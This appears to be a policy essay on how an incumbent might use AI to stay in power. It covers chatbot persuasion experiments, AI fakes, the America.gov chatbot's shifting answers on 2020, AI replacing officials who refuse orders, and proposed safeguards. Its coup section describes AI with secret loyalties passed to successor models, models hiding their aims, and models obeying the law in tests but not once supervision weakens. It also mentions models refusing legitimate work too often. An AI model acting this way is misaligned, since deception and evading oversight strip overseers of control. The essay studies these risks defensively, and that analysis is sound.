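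Votes for president are harder to change than opinions on issues. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). People moved 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate on a 100-point scale (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). Likely Trump voters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points toward her, about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020 (Bailey and Torres, *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025).

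The change in how people planned to vote was smaller. After talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, 1.41 percent more of the participants said they would vote for Trump, and 2.13 percent more said they would vote for Harris after talking to the pro-Harris one. The gains were larger in a similar experiment before Canada's 2025 election, at 5.0 percent for Mark Carney and 7.2 percent for Pierre Poilievre, perhaps because Americans already had firmer views of their candidates.

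*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots were more persuasive than elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters matched a chatbot only after hours of coaching, and only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. The chatbots' main advantage seems to be how many claims they can make in one conversation.

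| Experiment | Participants | Immediate effect | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, political issues | 76,977 | 9.4 points | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025, US candidates | 2,306 | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, AI against people | 6,923 | 12.9 points among those who returned | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

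### Why a campaign would get less

These were controlled online experiments, and the UK studies paid people to take part. Participants in the candidate study knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). In a real campaign, most people would close the chat or never open it, and those who stayed would also hear from the other side. A typical conversation in the 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers lasted 14 minutes, and few campaigns could get that much time from an undecided voter.

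Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. The 2025 UK experiments found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written. But in US tests reported in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. If a generic message works about as well, a campaign gains less from AI, because it could already send generic messages cheaply.

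Warning voters might help a little. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson gives some protection. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not be enough on its own, since earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that it did not make them less persuasive.

### Converting the effect into votes

About 5 million people voted in Georgia in 2020. Suppose that an incumbent's campaign there gets some of them to have a conversation like those in the US experiment, and that every 100 conversations produce 1.41 extra votes, the experiment's figure for Trump. The last column shows the result if only a third of the effect survives a month.

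| Share of voters who take part | Conversations | Votes gained, if just before voting | Votes gained, if a month earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100,000 | 1,410 | 470 |
| 10% | 500,000 | 7,050 | 2,350 |
| 25% | 1,250,000 | 17,625 | 5,875 |

The incumbent would need about 835,000 last-minute conversations, one for every six Georgia voters, to overcome Biden's 11,779-vote margin. Half as many would be enough if every vote gained came directly from the opponent. The estimate is rough because statistical error alone means the true effect could be less than half as large or about 60 percent larger, and people don't always vote as they say they will.

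Reaching that many people would be the hard part. According to ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), roughly 25 percent of American adults use chatbots every day, but they mostly choose what to talk about. So a campaign would have to draw them into a political conversation, whereas a company that ran a popular chatbot could slant its answers to questions they were already asking.

### Getting supporters to act

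AI may be better at mobilizing supporters than at converting opponents. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. People who had talked with a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. The effect was strongest among people who already supported the cause. The approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures.

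That result matters most after an election. An incumbent disputing a loss already has millions of supporters who believe the claim, and wants them to sign petitions, phone legislators and turn up at county meetings. Michigan's Mike Shirkey received nearly 4,000 texts in January 2021 after a single social media post. A campaign could use a chatbot to tell each supporter whom to call and to answer their doubts. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the experiments did not test whether AI can get people to do anything demanding or risky.

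### AI fakes in the 2024 and 2026 elections

The best-known AI fake of the 2024 election was a robocall that imitated Biden's voice. It went out two days before New Hampshire's January primary and urged voters to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for a rival Democrat, had commissioned it. Estimates of the number of calls range from 5,000 to 25,000. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression.

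In October 2024, a video appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, tearing up ballots marked for Trump. County officials quickly identified it as fake because the envelopes weren't theirs, and US intelligence agencies attributed it to Russian operatives. The video was staged and reached a large audience without AI.

In October 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterms, the Republican committee that works to elect senators posted a video that openly used AI to show Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, speaking words he had said to a reporter. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations now also use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

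None of this material came close to deciding a federal election, but its effect on voters is largely unknown because counts of calls or views do not measure how many people believed a fake.

The more influential claims about stolen elections have given false explanations for real material, such as the 2020 security footage from Atlanta. In 2026 the White House released four sets of documents, on election infrastructure, Chinese interference, a voter registration scheme in Michigan and noncitizens on voter rolls. In a speech, Trump combined them into a single account of a stolen election. Lawfare examined the releases and found that his conclusion did not follow from them, separately or together. In Michigan, for example, employees of a registration company had submitted fake applications to cheat their employer, and authorities said nobody had voted improperly as a result.

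A language model could do this work very well. It could connect thousands of genuine records into a fluent story, write a version for every county and answer each objection with several new claims. In the 2026 comparison with debaters, participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was giving them inaccurate information, and inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones. County staff already know from mass challenges that rebutting a claim takes longer than making it.

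AI can also help election officials respond to rumors. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, and AI-written material that refuted election rumors in advance made people less confident in them. A plain article worked about as well as a chatbot, so a county office could publish an article instead of building a chatbot.

The fading of the effects offers less protection after an election than before one. If a third of the effect lasts a month, some will remain when governors have to sign their certificates of ascertainment.

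### When true evidence is called fake

Because people know that AI can fabricate evidence, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake. In August 2024, Trump claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create a crowd in a photograph taken at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and news organizations had their own video of the crowd.

The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested how more than 15,000 Americans responded when politicians falsely dismissed true scandals as misinformation. The politicians won back some support if people had only read about the scandal, but gained little if people had seen a video. The tests took place before AI video was good enough to make such denials plausible. Video evidence may now be weaker protection against them, since viewers have better reason to doubt what they see.

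An incumbent could use the same tactic and claim that AI made a recording like the one of Trump's call to Brad Raffensperger. Trump defended what he said on that call and did not dispute that the recording was real. If a future president did dispute one, other people on the call could still testify under oath. That would probably satisfy a court, but it would take time and might not convince the president's supporters. For ballot counts, election offices can prepare by letting observers from both parties watch in person and by keeping their own time-stamped video.

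### What an incumbent has that a challenger lacks

Both sides can buy the same models, but an incumbent can also publish claims as findings of the US government. *Trump's administration is loaded with people who backed his false 2020 election claims* (Riccardi, 2026) reported that promoters of those claims now held federal office. In 2020, Attorney General William Barr refused to back Trump's fraud claims. A more compliant attorney general could give a hesitant county board a federal document to cite. Before the midterms, *Trump administration feud with California raises concerns president could try to intervene* (Nissenbaum, 2026) covered the administration's use of noncitizen data against as many as 20,000 California ballots. That effort depended on the same kind of authority.

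Government data are of limited use for tailoring messages. In the 2025 UK experiments, giving the model personal information about someone added only 0.43 points to its effect. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, however, notes that most scholars accept targeting can work, though some have questioned it. Data would probably help an incumbent more with deciding whom to contact, such as supporters who rarely vote. Campaigns already buy voter files for this, and tax, benefit or immigration records would add to these only if officials broke privacy law to share them. The Hatch Act bars most federal employees from using their official authority to influence an election, but it exempts the president and vice president.

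Influence over AI companies could be more useful to a president than data. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign has equal access to the best models, the companies that build them can favor one side by choosing which positions a model will argue for. A president can offer those companies federal contracts or threaten them with investigations. Voters would have trouble noticing any resulting bias. According to States United's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI search replaced its written summaries with lists of links in February 2026, more often for election questions than for others. There is no evidence that the government asked for that change, but it shows how easily a company can alter what voters read.

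### What the America.gov chatbot told people

On September 29, 2026, Trump launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government using Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. The chatbot's answers soon contradicted him. When asked about a 2028 campaign, it quoted the Twenty-Second Amendment and added that Trump had already won twice, according to *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026).

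Marc Elias, a Democratic election lawyer whose firm was suing the administration over possible deployments to polling places, questioned the chatbot that afternoon. He described its answers in Democracy Docket's *Even Trump's AI won't back his election lies*. The chatbot answered that Biden had won in 2020, that official sources did not document enough fraud to have changed a national result, and that federal law generally bars armed men from polling places. It also answered that the Constitution does not give a president "the power to set the rules for federal elections".

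Other people got different answers to the question about 2020.

| When | Who asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, during the launch | The Associated Press | Fraud did not change the outcome, then a refusal to answer "political questions" |
| September 29, afternoon | Elias | Biden won |
| September 30, about 9:15 a.m. | An Axios reporter | Refusal |
| September 30 | The reporter's colleague in Arkansas | Biden won, 306 to 232 |
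| September 30, later that day | The same Axios reporter | Biden won |

*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether anyone had changed the chatbot's settings, although some headlines said the White House had silenced it. The chatbot also kept contradicting Trump about inflation. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), David Nesting, a former federal technology official, suggested innocent explanations. The two models might treat the question differently, the site might be repeating stored answers, or the question might fall close to the models' limits on political topics. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation group, agreed that it could be chance but said the hidden rules might also be steering answers toward what the president wanted.

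Direct answers returned after the first refusals, which is evidence against a simple, permanent ban on the subject but does not rule out several hurried changes. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate information, and the agency that runs it did not immediately explain its rules. Elias's test cannot settle the matter either, because it was a single session by an opponent of the administration. Researchers could learn much more by asking the same questions hundreds of times a day from different places and publishing every answer.

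The chatbot's truthful answers about the 2020 election are mildly reassuring, because they suggest that a model trained on public records does not automatically repeat the president's claims. But officials can change its instructions without telling anyone, and its audience will probably grow. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that Trump signed an order requiring agencies to connect their services to the site, and that the next version, due in early 2027, should let people complete forms and applications. By the 2028 election, many Americans may use it for everyday business with the government. A confident wrong answer about who may vote or what documents they need would then do more harm than a refusal to say who won.

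### Could small effects decide an election?

Skeptics have good reasons to doubt that AI persuasion would keep an incumbent in power. Most Americans vote for the same party every time, and the chatbots in the 2024 experiment changed only one or two votes in every hundred. The two campaigns' chatbots would also largely cancel each other out. The pro-Harris chatbot did slightly better than the pro-Trump one, but the difference could be chance. Official claims can also persuade only so many people, because opponents distrust them and many supporters already believe them. The White House spent much of 2026 warning about fraud, and its party still lost the House by a wide margin.

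Even a small effect from AI persuasion could decide an election as close as 2020, but so could a good debate or a rise in gas prices. AI gives an incumbent a distinct advantage only if the other side can't match it, for example because a major chatbot favors one candidate.

After the vote, an incumbent would need to persuade far fewer people. In 2020, one more Republican abstention on Michigan's state board would have blocked certification there, at least until a court stepped in. Officials like Raffensperger and Rusty Bowers were hard to persuade, though, because they had the records or kept asking for proof. AI's advantage over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue. But a weak claim with a federal seal may be enough for an official who wants an excuse to refuse certification.

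## Using AI to replace officials who refuse orders

President Trump backed down at the Justice Department in January 2021 because its leaders were ready to resign together and he believed he could get nothing done without them. Such a threat would deter a president less if AI systems could do those officials' work. AI can already do some of the drafting and research, but it cannot certify an election, decide a case or vote in Congress. Those legal acts bind a president only if soldiers, agents and civil servants respect them, so the risk also depends on how many of them a president could replace with AI.

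### Why leaders need other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of them can refuse. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, also from the research group Forethought, gives the example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Their refusal probably prevented something worse.

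A leader with capable enough AI would not have to win these people over. Davidson and colleagues describe systems that outperform top human experts at strategy, hacking, weapons design and public administration, and robots that can replace soldiers. They acknowledged that such technology was far beyond the AI of April 2025, but estimated that by 2030 a leading company could run at least a million copies of such a system, each working around the clock.

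"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three things that would make a coup easier. One is AI that is loyal to an institution's leader, meaning it is trained to put that person's instructions above the law. A president could ask for this openly, because the commander in chief has a legitimate reason to want military systems to follow orders. A developer might then train a system to obey both the law and the president without specifying which comes first.

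Another risk is that someone could build an AI system with a secret loyalty, which appears to serve the army or an agency but actually works for one person. Davidson and colleagues think an AI company's chief executive is the most likely to do this, because AI systems increasingly help build their successors and could pass the loyalty on to them. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect.

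The last problem is exclusive access, in which a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else. This would be dangerous even if the army and civil service used no AI, because those few people could use theirs to plan, persuade and hack. It would also make the other two problems worse. For example, a president with a private AI adviser could ask it which military systems were likely to follow an illegal order.

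### From an elected leader to an executive coup

In an executive coup, a leader who took office lawfully removes the checks on that office until nobody can enforce them. Davidson and colleagues describe a hypothetical case:

1. The head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps personal access to the best systems.
2. The leader's party uses them to target voters and wins by landslides.
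3. The leader uses AI to watch the public and to bring lawsuits against selected opponents.
4. The AI systems attack the country's infrastructure. The leader blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers.
5. With few effective checks left, the leader dissolves the legislature and replaces it.

Some of these steps would be much harder than others in the United States. In the 2024 chatbot experiment, AI changed only one or two votes in a hundred, so winning by a landslide would require far more persuasive systems or control over what most people read. No emergency law lets a president dissolve Congress, so the last step would need force.

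Selective enforcement is more realistic. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers against chosen opponents. An incumbent could have AI agents search for violations in the tax filings, grant records and permits of every opposition governor and donor. Each resulting case might be valid, which would make the pattern hard to challenge in court.

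### Which refusals of 2020 could AI have replaced?

Among the people who refused to help overturn the 2020 election result, Trump needed some for their work and others for their legal power to take a particular step.

| Who refused | Work AI could do | What would still need a person |
|---|---|---|
| Law firms that left the campaign | Draft complaints for several states | A lawyer to sign them and a judge to agree |
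| Jeffrey Rosen and Richard Donoghue | Write letters like Jeffrey Clark's to state legislatures | A Justice Department leader to sign, then legislators to act |
| Senior officials ready to resign | Much of their department's research, drafting and case review | Lawyers to appear in court and agents to carry out searches |
| White House lawyers | Write a memo defending the seizure of voting machines | A presidential order, and soldiers or agents to obey it |
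| Brad Raffensperger | Compile lists of suspect voters | Georgia's certification |
| Legislative leaders in Arizona and Michigan | Draft resolutions and lobby members | Majority votes |
| Judges | Write arguments for them to consider | A ruling |
| Mike Pence | Write memos like John Eastman's | The vice president, whom the ECRA now limits to ministerial duties |

AI would have made the most difference inside the Justice Department, where officials' leverage came from their work. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein 2025) reports that Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing video, lets 20 people do work that once took 2,000. If AI ever sped up legal work as much, five loyal lawyers could replace 500. Legal work is harder to automate than spotting objects in video, but even a tenfold gain would let 50 loyal lawyers keep the department running.

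Mass resignations also warn Congress, the courts and the public that something is wrong. AI cannot prevent that warning, but it could reduce the number of people who know enough to object. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter point out in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (2026) that officials have exposed many scandals by leaking or speaking up, whereas the government will want AI systems that keep its secrets. Much of what is known about the pressure on the Justice Department comes from Donoghue's notes and other officials' testimony.

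AI would have helped much less with the states. Davidson and colleagues worry especially about leaders replacing electoral commission staff with loyal AI. A US president cannot do that, because states and counties choose the people who run elections. A governor or secretary of state allied with the president could automate more of a state's election office, but the official whose name goes on the certificate would still be legally responsible for it.

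### A president with tighter control

An incumbent could use AI to control officials without replacing them. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, argues that AI could make the "unitary executive" practical for the first time. Under this theory, the Constitution places all executive power under the president, but one person cannot supervise nearly 3 million employees. In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office and say "Do this! Do that!", and nothing would happen.

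Rozenshtein imagines the White House training a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Federal employees would have to submit their memos and decisions to the model, which would check them against the president's likely wishes. Aides would regularly show the president a sample of its answers and correct any drift. In 2025 the cost-cutting office DOGE reportedly used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to emails about their work, though Rozenshtein does not know how far the effort went. The same method could be used to search staff messages for signs of disloyalty.

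There is a democratic case for this kind of control. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith asks Rozenshtein why such control would be bad, given that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy. If a president campaigned on speeding up permits, career staff who quietly stalled would frustrate the voters' choice. The Supreme Court has made a similar argument, noting that only the president and vice president are "elected by the entire Nation". Its *Slaughter* decision on the president's power to remove officials was an important step in a long conservative campaign for presidential control, but The UnPopulist notes that some progressives have supported the same reasoning.

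Rozenshtein replies that people should imagine the power in the hands of a president they oppose. He also thinks Congress and the civil service help express what the public wants. Goldsmith's argument depends on the AI obeying the law, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee.

The democratic case for using AI to replace officials who refuse orders is persuasive for ordinary policy, where the president is carrying out a program that voters chose. It is much weaker for orders about an election, because the authority a president gets from winning one election cannot justify interfering with the next.

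Goldsmith also doubts that the government could build such a system within three to five years. Presidents can also be hard to predict. Trump said he would not have wanted a second strike on a boat that US forces attacked near Venezuela in 2025, but Rozenshtein guessed from Trump's record that he would have approved it. A model trained on that record might make the same prediction. Rozenshtein answers that the model only has to reflect the president's wishes better than the current staff do, and that even a 10 percent gain in presidential power would matter.

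### What if machines controlled the use of force?

A president whose robots could surround the Capitol might ignore governors' certificates and court rulings, which have no force unless people act on them. The president would not have to automate the whole military. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Small forces can succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene. Soldiers in established democracies are less likely to stand aside, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

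Public evidence from 2026 does not show automation near that level. A federal inventory dated April 13 listed 3,611 uses of AI across the executive branch, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. But the inventory counts projects, and one project might be a chatbot that summarizes documents. In May, *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* concluded that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" the executive branch.

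Forethought cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude was used in the US raid on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and helped with targeting in the conflict with Iran. An experimental F-16 controlled by AI has also fought human pilots in mock dogfights. In these cases AI was supporting human forces or being tested, so they don't show that an army could hold a government building without soldiers.

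A president who wanted to stay past noon on January 20 would therefore still need many people to cooperate. For now, AI reduces the need for planners and analysts more than the need for armed people. Needing fewer planners and analysts could still help with smaller operations, such as sending a few dozen agents to seize ballots in a decisive county.

There are few legal limits on military AI. A Defense Department directive is the only rule specifically for autonomous weapons, and an administration could withdraw it at any time, according to Forethought. There are no rules specifically for the military's general-purpose AI.

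Under a June 2026 executive order, some parts of the government can also use the most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. If a company finished a much stronger model just after the 2028 election, that head start could cover most of the 36 days before states must issue their certificates of ascertainment. The advantage would depend on how much better the new model was than the previous ones, which everyone else would still be using.

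### Could such AI arrive before January 2029?

Recent forecasts put some of the necessary AI before both the November 2028 election and the end of the term.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

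Lifland and colleagues' main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation group, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the increase to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, and then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Time before the 2028 election | Time before the term ends |
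|---|---|---|---|
| Their full model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 | 21 months | 23 months |
| Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 | 14 to 16 months | 16 to 18 months |
| Anthropic's automation of research tasks continues its trend | Late 2027 | About 11 months | About 13 months |
| Reported gains in staff productivity keep growing | Mid-2028 | About 5 months | About 7 months |

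These methods rely on much of the same evidence from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also changed quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved the expected date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, he still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

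*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that AI might go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, a period that includes both the election and the end of the term. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was more skeptical and put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent, but that is consistent with its arrival later in 2027 or in 2028.

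An AI company could have such a system well before a federal agency used it for important work. Agencies would have to buy it, connect it to their files and trust it with decisions, and governments are slow to adopt software. A determined president could speed up adoption for a small team in the White House or the Justice Department. Replacing soldiers would take longer because someone would have to build and deploy robots. If the November forecasts are right, an incumbent in late 2028 could plausibly have AI able to do most of the legal and analytical work that officials might refuse to do, but probably not an automated army.

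### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over officials' work, developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, as officials are supposed to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents in general. It warns about "AI henchmen", which would serve their users' interests even if that meant breaking the law. Under its proposal, the law would place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights, and the government would have to show that a system obeyed the law before using it for sensitive work. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that the agents should obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

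In 2020, a law-following AI agent with access to the Justice Department's files could have seen that Clark's letter to Georgia misrepresented the department's investigations, and refused to write it. Eastman's plan is a harder case because he argued that the law it broke was unconstitutional. A president could ask the Justice Department for a legal opinion supporting such a view, then have government AI treat the opinion as binding.

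Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, raises two further objections. A model might obey the law in tests but behave differently once supervision weakened. It might also follow a law's wording while defeating its purpose, and training it to respect the purpose would bring back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, a concept that is hard to apply to AI.

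An official could also deceive the system. Davidson and colleagues point out that AI usually has less context than a human employee, so someone could give it false information about recent events. A leader with a stronger private model could use that model to search for legal arguments that the government's systems would accept.

Another concern is that a company could limit what an elected president can do by deciding how its model interprets the law. A model that refused too often would also get in the way of legitimate work. Limits based on clear statutes would be easier to defend than limits based on a company's general judgment about what is good for democracy.

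Agencies could set every AI system's presidential authorizations to expire at noon on January 20, when the president's term ends, so that only the next lawful president or acting president could renew them. The systems would then stop taking the old president's orders without having to resolve an election dispute. But engineers would need to protect the setting from last-minute changes, and a court might still have to decide who could renew the authorizations.

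### Records and outside audits

AI agents can leave a much fuller record than officials do, because software can save every instruction and action. Forethought proposes that agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, that the law treat these logs as federal records, and that software flag suspicious activity to a court or congressional committee. It also proposes giving the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, more capacity to examine AI in national security, and giving national security whistleblowers a clearer right to talk to Congress.

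The logs would be useful only if someone outside the president's control could read them. Government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping any data, so the administration might hold the only copy and could classify or delete it. Storing copies with another branch of government would make deletion harder but give foreign spies another target.

Reviewing logs afterwards may catch misuse that takes many steps, such as a long campaign of selective investigations, but it would be too late to stop an armed system that needed only one order. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* warns that an AI agent might finish a task before a judge could block it. For actions that courts could not easily reverse, such as seizing ballots, a required delay or a second official's approval would probably help more than a log.

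### Several suppliers

Davidson and colleagues want the military to buy AI from several independent companies, so that no single compromised system could control most military equipment. They also recommend that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Buying from several companies would help less if their products all relied on the same underlying model.

Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts, but a president can resist them. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld that label in September. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence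 its models was itself a security risk.

The government is reasonably concerned that a company that can change a military system from outside could also misuse it. However, an administration that can punish one supplier for setting limits may discourage others from setting their own. It can also avoid suppliers' limits by using an open model such as Llama, which its developer cannot take back.

### Access for Congress, courts and states

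Wider access to strong AI would reduce the advantage of a president who had it first. Davidson and colleagues suggest sharing planning and research tools broadly, including with all political parties, but giving the most powerful hacking tools first to people who protect important systems. Under that rule, it would make sense to give state election offices the hacking tools early. With the same legal tools as the Justice Department, state attorneys general could answer its lawsuits and threats within days.

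Sharing access to a dangerous AI system is risky, since each additional user might leak or misuse it. Even with equal access, Congress and the courts would move more slowly than a president, who can give one instruction to the whole executive branch. Congress has to negotiate, and judges have to hear both sides. AI could help judges search a long record, but they would still need time to decide.

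### Getting rules past a president

Most of these protections would be stronger as laws, because a president can cancel executive orders and agency policies. Forethought suggests adding them to the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. It also favors putting into law an existing executive order that requires government AI to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow the government's adoption of AI, which could help foreign rivals, so it prefers the rules that would reduce the government's capabilities least.

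Rozenshtein's main concern is that a president can veto any bill limiting presidential power. If every member voted, Democrats would need up to 32 Republican votes in the new House and up to 13 in the Senate to override a veto. That would be difficult, but Congress did override Trump's veto of the annual defense bill on January 1, 2021.

Congress usually passes the defense bill in December. A bill passed in December 2027 would leave almost 11 months before the next presidential election, while one passed in December 2028 would leave only a few weeks before the president's term ended.
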